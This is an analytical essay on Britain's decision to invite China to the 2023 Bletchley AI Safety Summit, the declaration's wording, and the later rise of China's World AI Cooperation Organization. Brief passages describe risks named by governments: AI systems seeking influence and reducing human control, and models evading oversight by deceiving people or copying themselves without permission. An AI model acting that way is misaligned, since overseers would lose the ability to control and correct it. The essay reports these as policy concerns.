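A better reply to Truss is that some commitments need little trust. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Britain and China might agree on minimum tests for models before release, because both want to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. China would have its own reasons to keep such an agreement, but far less reason to give up surveillance that helps the ruling party stay in power. Truss's argument is therefore strong when applied to commitments on human rights, and fairly weak when applied to commitments on keeping bioweapons from terrorists.

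The claim that China breaks its agreements is also hard to reconcile with the argument for agreeing among allies first, which assumes that a later deal with China would be worth having. If China breaks whatever it signs, preparing better for the negotiation might improve the text of the deal but not China's compliance with it.

According to the credibility argument, China will sign declarations and carry on as before. The Bletchley Declaration is a poor test of this because it is broad and non-binding, so a government could change very little and still claim to be following it. A much better test would be whether China kept a specific commitment that required it to give up something it valued.

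Duncan Smith's worry about looking weak is harder to test, since it depends on what officials in Beijing privately concluded. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the invitation was politically difficult but correct, and that Britain had been well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. That suggests the invitation improved Britain's diplomatic standing, at least among people who wanted it to play that role.

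### Shared problems and the wider rivalry

Drexel's own objection was that China would not keep AI safety separate from its rivalry with the United States. He told Henshall that American diplomats often made the same complaint about climate change, space debris and biological risks, which they saw as shared problems and tried to keep out of the rivalry. In their view, China "chronically subordinates these kinds of common interest issues" to its manoeuvring against America. Drexel called this the American perception, and Chinese diplomats would no doubt describe the talks differently.

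Drexel heard hints of the problem at Bletchley. Wu Zhaohui, who led the Chinese delegation, defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls.

But the United States had also tied AI to the rivalry. Drexel said Washington had declared "something close to economic war on China", especially over AI. It would be odd to expect Beijing to discuss the safety of AI models while ignoring the dispute over chips.

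Trager answered that rivals can cooperate on a common interest without repairing the whole relationship, as with the non-proliferation treaty. Drexel himself described how rivalry might help. If China's leaders decided that the export controls made it impossible to keep pace with American developers, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. Like the motive Clifford gave for China's signing, this one would probably last only as long as China felt behind.

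If Drexel's diplomats are right, China's willingness to work on AI safety should rise and fall with its relations with Washington, even if the risks stay the same. Trager would expect at least some of the work to continue when relations are bad. Leaving China out of the first summit would not have avoided the problem, because Beijing could have raised the same grievance about chips in any later negotiation with the allies.

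## Britain's compromise: partial attendance and a shared declaration

Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden defended including China in some of the summit's discussions but not others. In September he told the Financial Times that he did not think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without China. He said he was "totally clear" about the implications for national security, and that Britain's differences with less democratic governments should not stop it from talking to them. On the summit's first day, he told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join" (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023).

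This fitted Britain's stated policy on China. The Integrated Review Refresh, the government's 2023 update of its foreign and security strategy, called China a systemic challenge but left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations", depending on the choices China made. Chatham House thought the invitation was consistent with this policy. Two days before the summit, it recommended a cautious approach that might win over doubters at home and among allies, and warned that China seemed to be keeping open the option to withdraw at the last minute.

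The compromise could work only if organisers could separate subjects by sensitivity. A country reveals little by agreeing with a rival that an AI model could help someone make a pathogen, but it reveals more by discussing the tests for that ability. The plan could disappoint if the open sessions produced a text with little in it, or if China resented the sessions it could not attend.

### Day one

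Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister, shared the stage with Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan at the opening plenary on 1 November. Britain had announced an AI safety institute a week earlier, and Raimondo said the United States would set up its own. She said it also wanted more shared research and "policy alignment across the globe". Donelan called the Chinese officials' attendance a "massive" gesture, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). She compared AI to climate change, where countries that act separately achieve too little.

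Delegates then split up for two rounds of four discussions. The first round covered misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. In the second, they discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about those risks.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the discussion of unpredictable advances. Its summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) calls for rigorous testing of new frontier models in secure conditions. It also warns that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release. In his closing remarks, Yi said that every country should have something like an AI safety institute, and that this would not be enough without "an AI safety network, working together", as quoted in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit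 has only emphasized global divides*. He spoke as an academic and not for his government, but he was publicly asking for a network of institutes a year before other governments founded one without China.

Critics of the invitation had expected China's presence to make delegates less open. The roundtable summaries are some evidence against this, at least for frontier risks. Participants in the session on loss of control considered restrictions on frontier development and "potentially even a pause" in some of it. But Britain published the summaries without saying who held which view, so they don't show whether any Chinese official was in that session. Military AI also came up, although the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) notes that it was not the main subject on either day.

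### Wu's speech

Much of Wu's speech was about who should develop AI and who should write the rules for it. According to the official translation reported by Coulter, Sandle and James for Reuters, he said that countries "regardless of their size and scale" had equal rights to develop and use AI. He also called on countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public "on open source terms", meaning that developers would publish their models for anyone to download and modify. He wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance.

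He spoke more generally about safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that he called for stronger management of technological risks and for AI to stay under human control. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him on a "people-centred approach" that would benefit all. He offered to enhance "dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides.

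The delegation also used the summit to promote China's Global AI Governance Initiative, then two weeks old, and planned bilateral talks with other countries. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says the delegation wanted an international mechanism "with universal participation". English versions of Wu's speech vary between "global" and "broad" participation. "Universal" would point more clearly to the United Nations than to a summit whose host chooses the guests. But Xinhua also called the summit an important platform for dialogue, so Beijing wasn't dismissing it.

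Wu's defence of open release conflicted with the summary from Yi's roundtable that same day. Yi said that his generation of computer scientists had benefited greatly from open-source software such as Linux, but he asked how anyone could prevent the misuse of large AI models that were open to everybody. The disagreement did not follow national lines, because Meta, an American company, also favoured open release. Drexel pointed out that China had its own interest in open release, which makes Wu's speech weak evidence of how worried Beijing was about misuse, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

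### What the declaration contains

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the benefits of AI. Its signatories affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and hope to use it in health, education, food security, science and clean energy. They welcome existing international efforts to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms.

The signatories also address risks from everyday uses of AI, in areas such as housing, employment and justice. They list fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight as concerns, along with manipulated or deceptive content. They call all of these "critically important" but mostly leave them to existing forums.

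The passage on frontier AI is the most substantive. It covers some narrow systems that could cause harm as well as general-purpose models. The signatories name two sources of substantial risk:

- **Intentional misuse.** They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making problems such as disinformation worse.
- **Loss of control.** The text describes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to do what people mean it to do.

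They attribute these risks partly to the models' behaviour being hard to predict, because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They also recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". China and the United States thus both accepted in writing that an advanced model might do catastrophic damage by accident. Garfinkel and Heim had wanted an early shared position of this kind, although the sentence only describes a danger and does not require anyone to act on it.

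The declaration assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. The governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. But the declaration sets no threshold at which a developer must stop and names no authority to check the tests.

The governments agreed on a two-part agenda. The first part was to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second was for each country to build its own "risk-based policies", working with others "as appropriate" and accepting that approaches may differ. This part included more transparency from companies, metrics and tools for testing, and more public-sector expertise. The signatories also undertook to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on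 frontier safety, but this general commitment created no organisation.

None of the declaration's verbs creates a legal duty. The signatories mostly "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "note". The firmest verb is "resolve", which they use four times to promise cooperation, support for research and continued dialogue. "Must" appears once, in a clause saying that safety must be considered throughout the life of an AI system, without saying who must consider it. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The only plan with a date is to meet again in 2024, which the signatories "look forward" to doing.

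Any government would therefore find it very hard to break the declaration. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that it would have no real impact on how countries regulate AI, and that the EU's planned AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the new G7 code all had more substance. This was true for every signatory, so China committed to no less by signing than the others did.

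### Did Britain change the wording to get China's signature?

This can be partly checked against a leaked draft. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from a version dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to attendees. Several phrases in it differ from the text that governments issued on 1 November.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
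|---|---|---|
| General principle | AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
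| Powerful models | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

Most of the changes to the draft declaration made it milder, though the word "catastrophic" stayed in. The biggest change was probably to the passage on loss of control, where the draft had described AI systems seeking influence for themselves.

There is no public evidence that any of these changes was made for China. Other governments were negotiating too, and the European Commission, for example, wanted the agreed approach to fit the EU's AI legislation. China would also have been an unlikely source of the largest change, because Wu called for AI to stay under human control in his speech that day.

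Some phrases in the final text suit Beijing, such as the two references to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". But the testing statement, which China did not back, contains very similar language about "locally applicable legal frameworks". The emphasis on developing countries matches Wu's speech, but would also have appealed to India, Brazil, Kenya and others. The final text kept its reference to human rights and fundamental freedoms, and China signed it.

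The declaration mentions neither surveillance nor military AI, as one would expect from Bradford's argument. The leaked draft can't show whether Britain left them out to get China's signature, because Britain circulated it four weeks after confirming China's invitation. British officials already wanted that signature by then and could have left out difficult subjects from the beginning. Only a draft from before the invitation could show whether they had ever meant to include them.

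Officials aimed to finish the declaration's wording by 25 October, and Dowden announced China's acceptance the next day. If officials met that deadline, Beijing may have known roughly what it would be signing before it publicly agreed to come.

### Where was Wu on day two?

On 2 November Sunak chaired what Britain called a meeting of "like-minded senior representatives" from governments around the world. Wu was missing from the list of participants, the official handshakes and the group photograph. When a journalist asked why he had excluded China from the final day, Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. The Guardian reported that Britain had kept China out of the sensitive talks.

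The next day China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. It referred questions about his absence from the public events to the British hosts, and a British government spokesperson would not comment on individual countries. The report *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* went further, stating that he attended the leaders' meetings.

Most of these accounts are compatible if Wu was at a different meeting from Sunak's. The UK government's programme, published two weeks earlier, planned two parallel meetings. Sunak would bring together a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN for Sunak's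 first session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. A second session would add the AI companies. The article did not list China for either session.

Several details suggest that Wu was with Donelan's group:

- His ministry called the meeting "ministerial", which fits both his rank and the group of counterparts that Donelan was hosting.
- All the countries represented at Bletchley agreed that day to support a scientific report on frontier AI, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *State of the Science Report* (2023) statement. The UK government's summary of the summit says that digital ministers committed to working on it together.
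- Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended the closed final session with Sunak and US Vice President Kamala Harris. One of its subjects was how best to engage other countries, "including China", he wrote (Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*). That would have been a slightly strange thing to discuss in front of Wu.

The Chinese claim also predates any questions about Wu's absence, so it wasn't invented afterwards to save face. On the first evening, Xing (2023) wrote in *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England*, published in the state-run China Daily, that the delegation was attending on both days.

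More likely than not, Wu joined the ministers and missed Sunak's sessions, and the report placing him with the leaders confused the two groups. But no published source names the room he was in, and there are two reasons for doubt. Britain could easily have ended the confusion by saying that Wu had been with the other ministers, and it chose not to. The two tracks also overlapped in subject. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for the second day include a roundtable under Dowden on international priorities for the next five years, which was also the announced theme of Sunak's first session.

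If so, he missed the more sensitive part of the day. The published summaries of the ministerial roundtables cover deepfakes in elections, skills, public services, development goals and nominations to the panel advising on Bengio's report. Allies would have had little reason to hide these topics from China.

Britain's silence may have had more to do with appearances. Reuters reported speculation that the government wanted to show a united front, and noted that Wu was junior to the other participants, so protocol may have kept him out of the photograph. Sunak also had critics in his own party who would have disliked a picture of him with a Chinese vice-minister. China's partial inclusion was noticed in Beijing, where the Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* quoted Dowden's remark under the heading "Toxic competition".

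### The testing statement

The main result of Sunak's meeting was a separate statement on testing AI models, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Sunak said that until then only the companies had tested their new models for safety, and that governments should not rely on them to "mark their own homework" (Axios, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, 2023).

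Ten countries and the EU backed the statement: the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Ten companies also backed it: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind (which the statement lists separately), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent also attended the summit but were not among the backers.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Testing statement |
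|---|---|---|
| Who backed it | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | 10 countries, without China, the EU and 10 companies |
| Developers' role | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouragement to be open about their plans | A responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests and to address vulnerabilities |
| Governments' role | Build their own policies and cooperate on research | See that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, before and after release |
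| What they would share | A scientific understanding of the risks | Test results, where this is safe, with countries where the model will be in use |

The governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, explore staff exchanges, and work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards. Britain said its new AI Safety Institute would have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models.

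The statement is more specific than the declaration but not much more binding. In it, governments "recognise their increasing role" in testing, "plan" to invest and "will plan to" collaborate. Axios described the agreement as non-binding. The UK government's summary of the summit went further than the text, saying that participants agreed to "state-led testing" before release and that companies agreed to let independent testers evaluate the next versions of their models. The statement makes neither promise explicitly. A UK government press release was closer to the text when it said that responsibility for judging safety would no longer lie solely with the companies.

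The smaller group therefore went further on who should test models and when, and on sharing the results, but it did not accept firmer legal obligations. China's absence may have made the allies more willing to discuss national security, which the statement repeatedly names as something to test for but the declaration doesn't mention.

The two texts were easy to confuse. Even Cuéllar, who had been at the final session, wrote a week later that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, had signed up to testing models before release. The official list of participants contradicts him.

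China's technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why it had not agreed to the testing proposal. Britain may never have offered China the text, since Sunak credited the deal to "like-minded governments and AI companies" and Dowden had already said that such sessions might not be appropriate for China. Or Beijing may have seen the text and disliked it. No public document shows which happened.

China's absence from the list is weak evidence that it refused to join, because 17 other countries that had signed the declaration were missing too. They included India and Brazil, as well as Israel and Switzerland, whose absence nobody took as a sign of hostility to testing. But the wording would have made it difficult for China to join later, because governments were to work on evaluations with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China arguably had the capabilities, but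 the allies would have had to decide that its interests were aligned with theirs. The participants said they would look to expand their cooperation to further countries, but not how a country could qualify.

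## The objection that the summit was still a club

Two days before Britain confirmed China's invitation, Chinese state media were complaining about its terms. People in London were talking about China attending "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, called it "ludicrous" that a leading AI power should send a delegation to await the decisions of "like-minded" countries. The editorial blamed American pressure and said the summit seemed designed to let a "US-led club" impose its rules. It told Sunak to "show some backbone" and invite China as a full participant.

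Truss opposed inviting a Chinese delegation. These critics, along with some scholars in Europe who had quite different concerns, thought that including one changed little because the British government still chose the guests, the subject and who attended each session.

### China's complaint about its own seat

In September 2023 the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit. Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, responded in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), published the day before the summit opened. He said the "like-minded" countries were following the American approach of excluding China and forming a "small circle" of core allies. Britain then left China out of the testing talks on the second day, which was much of what he had objected to.

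Shen Yi, who studies cyberspace at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the same newspaper that the summit might lose all its significance if China stayed away. He also expected most Western countries to pay "scant attention" to any declaration once they had signed it, which was close to what Truss had said about China five days earlier.

The complaint was mostly about China's standing. Qin said that AI governance needed the whole international community, but the China Daily editorial does not mention developing countries. The Global Times article cited a brokerage's estimate that China had at least 130 large language models, 40% of the world's total, compared with about 50% for the United States. That is a good reason to give China a full seat, but not to give one to Laos or Togo. A summit limited to the few countries that build frontier models would fully meet that argument.

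### The countries that London did not invite

Sebastián Lehuedé, the Cambridge researcher who wrote the Media@LSE essay, argued more broadly that representation had never been one of the summit's goals. He contrasted Sunak's talk of a "truly global" expert panel with the government's description of the event as a gathering of "a small number of countries" that had already done some thinking about AI. The 28 countries that endorsed the declaration make up about 15% of the UN's members.

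The exclusion looks less severe by population, since the 28 countries included China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria and had about 60% of the world's people. Britain could also reply that only a few countries had companies able to build a frontier model, and that a hundred people can discuss a new subject more easily than a thousand. But the point about companies concerns who can cause the danger, not who might suffer from it. The ministers' own argument about borders applies equally to the 165 UN members that weren't on the list.

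Lehuedé also objected to the agenda. He thought that misuse and loss of control were hypothetical dangers that suited the AI industry, and that they meant little to countries already living with AI's costs. His examples included:

- residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, who were fighting a planned Google data centre that would use 169 litres of water a second in an area with severe drought
- workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling data for AI companies, some of it distressing
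- indigenous communities in South America that were losing trees and flamingos to lithium mining

Chile and Kenya both signed the Bletchley Declaration, so a longer guest list would not have answered this objection. The critic wanted the summit to discuss different problems. He called the dangers hypothetical, which was true of most of them in 2023, but governments usually want to discuss a threat such as an engineered pathogen before it exists. His point about the agenda is stronger, because the signatories left everyday harms such as bias largely to other forums, many of which also have few members.

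The problem extended beyond this summit. Natorski (2025) writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that although there are hundreds of guides and frameworks for AI, only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. He describes the result as a governance deficit across many parts of the world.

### What China proposed

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a month after Britain confirmed the invitation. A foreign ministry spokesperson said it set out China's proposals on AI development, security and governance. In the preamble, the Chinese government asks countries to give development and security equal weight, to reach consensus through dialogue, and to build "open, fair and effective" mechanisms for governing AI. Two years later, China (2025) submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology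 as its contribution to the commission's work on AI.

Lehuedé compared the initiative favourably with the British summit because it covered more subjects and encouraged developing countries to take part. He also noted that the BRICS group, then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had announced an AI study group in August.

China went on to do much of this work at the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on AI "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries get the skills, computing power and data to use and regulate AI. In 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists all of these and argues for a global safety framework centred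 on the UN. Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told diplomats in July 2026 that China saw the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI, as reported in China Daily's *China: UN a solid platform for AI cooperation* (2026).

### A principle and an interest

The principle that every state should have a say does not depend on China. Moses Jeres, a Zambian diplomat, told Fu's briefing that most African countries had the ambition and talent for AI but lacked computing power, and that China's promises on access to it were "of real consequence". In Xinhua's *专家：中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026), the head of a Singaporean institute for the digital economy said that rules made by a few countries or companies could hardly represent the world. He added that controlling risks without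 helping poorer countries build their own capacity could create a new inequality. Both men may still be right even though Chinese state media chose to publish their remarks.

China also stands to gain from this principle. It has many partners in the General Assembly, and countries that receive Chinese training and models may well prefer Chinese technical standards later. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and had been gaining influence in Southeast Asia through capacity-building (TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

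Principle and self-interest are hard to separate here because they usually lead to the same policy. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, China presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI. The models might do that, and they would also win users for Chinese companies. The 2023 editorial is one of the few cases where the two differed, and in it China Daily asked for a better position for China. At Bletchley, however, Wu did ask for developing countries to have more say.

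China did not stop at the UN, which is one sign that interest matters a good deal. If the UN is the main channel, China needs to explain why it also wants a separate organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Fu said that the organisation would complement the UN's work. At the same briefing, Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, praised China's work on capacity-building but added that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

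### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

The 29 countries that signed an agreement to establish a global AI cooperation body include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report). Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's legislature ratified the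 agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were now 38 founding members (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)).

The named signatories include no G7 country and no member of the EU. These countries all appear to have stayed out, along with Australia and the others that usually join Western AI bodies. Nobody seems to have turned them away, since Fu said that all countries were welcome.

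WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its planned work mostly concerns access to AI. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a state news agency report, says the organisation will give priority to capacity-building, then match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years when he opened the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) also reports his promise of AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

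No published description of WAICO gives it a role in testing models for dangerous capabilities. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications agencies, comes closest. It lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, and those could eventually include safety standards. But 孙 and 周 report an assurance that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints or limits on any country's AI development. Governments that want to attract members quickly have good reason to promise this, but the promise would make strict testing hard to introduce later.

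Shortly before the signing, researchers mostly based at Tsinghua University in Beijing compared 15 AI forums and agreements. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored how open each one was, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body that any state can join. They also gave each an "orientation" score by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. Some of their scores are:

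| Forum or text | Openness | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 0.30 | −1.5 |
| Bletchley summit | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| China's 2023 initiative | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 |

The researchers scored the documents using their own judgement and did not formally test whether other people would score them the same way. Still, they seem about right to classify Bletchley as a club even with China in it, and to rate it well above the G7 for openness.

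WAICO's perfect score for openness is based on its rules, not on who has joined. With 38 members, it is only somewhat larger than the group that signed at Bletchley, and it lacks the United States, which leads in frontier AI. Countries outside WAICO chose not to join, whereas most of those absent from Bletchley were not invited. This difference matters for fairness, but it matters much less if the aim is a rule that covers everyone who builds dangerous models, because such a rule needs both the United States and China, whatever the reason for either one's absence.

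### Was 2023 a passing chance?

Garfinkel and Heim saw 2023 as a brief chance to involve China in writing the rules. Britain invited China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration and then kept building its own institutions. Three explanations are plausible: the claim may have been wrong, Britain may have included China too little for it to work, or China might have signed and built its own institutions whatever Britain did.

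The first argument against the claim is that China had published its own programme for AI governance before its delegation arrived at Bletchley, and was still submitting the same text to the UN two years later. Guey and colleagues cite research from 2021 showing that China had long wanted to make the rules for AI rather than follow those of others. If Beijing had largely settled its approach by October, a two-day summit in November was unlikely to change it.

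But that approach was mainly about sovereignty, development and access. Beijing's views on frontier risk were less settled. It published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. The World Internet Conference report credits China's recent texts, including these two, with addressing loss of control. So China was still writing its guidance on frontier risk after the summit. The passing-chance claim looks wrong about AI governance in general, but it could be right about frontier risk.

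China's state media had said that Britain offered too little. The timing of Xi's initiative is consistent with that claim, because reports that China would attend only part of the summit were circulating a month before he announced it. A government that expects to be left out of the important meetings has a reason to prepare its own. If this explanation is right, full participation might have led China to put more effort into the summits and less into Shanghai.

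That is hard to believe, given what WAICO is for. A seat in Sunak's meeting would have given China a say in how governments test models, but it would not have trained officials in Laos or brought computing power to Zambia. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary on the ratification in the state newspaper Economic Daily, also gives different reasons for acting quickly, namely that governance is fragmented and developing countries are badly under-represented. Official reasons are not always the real ones, but China also waited 21 months after Bletchley to propose WAICO, which would be slow for a response to a slight.

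China would most likely have done both in any case. Signing a non-binding declaration committed it to very little and gave it a voice on frontier risk. Founding an organisation gave it a headquarters, an agenda of its own and a reason for dozens of governments to visit Shanghai. China did something similar in development finance when it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016 while remaining a member of the World Bank. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the new bank, but none of them appears among WAICO's signatories, which suggests that the Western response has changed more than China's approach.

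This explanation is weak because it fits almost anything China might have done after 2023. It would be less plausible if China stopped endorsing joint texts with Western governments once it could use its own organisation, WAICO, instead. WAICO is still being set up, so it is too early to tell.

If the explanation is right, neither leaving China out nor inviting it more generously would have prevented WAICO. Viscount Camrose had warned that snubbing China could produce a "bipolar world". Guey and colleagues now describe a second pole forming in AI governance, even though Britain invited China. But Camrose was worried about two rival ways of making frontier models safe, and WAICO has not yet offered one.

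## Whether agreement on frontier risk followed

After Bletchley, China signed the main texts of the Paris and New Delhi summits, which do not deal with catastrophic risk, but not the ministers' statement from Seoul, which does. By late 2026 its most concrete agreements on the dangers of AI were with the United States, in talks that did not include Britain. Supporters of the invitation can also point to an international scientific report that China has worked on from the start, and to frontier-model safety frameworks that China did not have in 2023. It is much less clear how much of this the invitation caused.

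### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, without China, and ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. The same group had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. China joined the ministers' in-person meeting the next day but did not sign the resulting Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed.

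The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration. They named specific severe risks, including that a model could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards.

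Beijing gave no public reason for not signing at Seoul. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but did not sign at Seoul, so a missing signature is weak evidence of an objection. But China's decision fits Matt Clifford's doubt that Britain could have secured agreement even to the Bletchley text by May 2024, and signing the Seoul text meant agreeing to more.

One Chinese company, the Beijing large language model developer Zhipu AI, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also agreed to publish their frameworks for doing this by the next summit, in Paris. Zhipu and several other signatories had not done so when that summit opened. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both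 been guests at Bletchley, did not sign the commitments.

France and India chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but added nothing about catastrophic risk. China joined in this commendation although it had not signed the main text at Seoul.

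The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The American reasons must be inferred mostly from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Fifteen months after working hard for China's signature, Britain rejected a text that China accepted, partly because Britain considered it too weak on security.

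China, the United States and Britain all signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. It had the support of 88 countries and international organisations, far more than the Bletchley declaration. Most of it concerns access to AI, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. On safety, the signatories agreed that AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust, and listed some voluntary initiatives.

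France tried again on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. Neither China nor the United States did. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

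| Text | China | United States | What it contains on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Names weapons and evasion of human oversight as severe risks, and plans thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Nothing beyond praise for the earlier summits |
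| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Nothing specific, only general support for secure AI |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing and alerts about serious incidents, but no common risk limits |

Bletchley is the only one of the five where both countries signed a text about catastrophic harm. Both also signed at New Delhi, so they were still willing to sign a text together, as long as it asked for little and avoided the subject of the first summit.

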